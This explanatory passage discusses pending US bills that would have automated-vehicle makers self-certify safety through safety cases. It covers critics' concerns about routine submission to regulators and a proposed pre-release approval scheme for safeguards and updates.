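Some proposals in Congress combine self-certification with a safety case. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* describes a bill that would have makers of automated trucks certify, with claims, arguments and evidence, that their trucks are at least as safe as human-driven ones. A House committee approved it on 22 May 2026. Sidley considers it an open question how regulators would judge whether a safety case is adequate. Congress does not appear to have settled the matter by 18 November, when *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reported that campaigners wanted Democrats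 to abandon the transportation bill.

The SELF DRIVE Act, also pending, would require makers of automated vehicles to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that the draft did not require companies to submit their cases routinely, Smart Cities Dive reports. His objection seems right, because a case requested only after a crash helps regulators assign blame but does nothing to prevent that crash.

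Authorities could also approve the specification, the safeguards and the operating conditions before release, and let the company certify routine updates to the policy within those limits, much as F3269's developers intended. Authorities would still have to approve any update that changed a safeguard or anything a safeguard depends on, which often includes the perception software.
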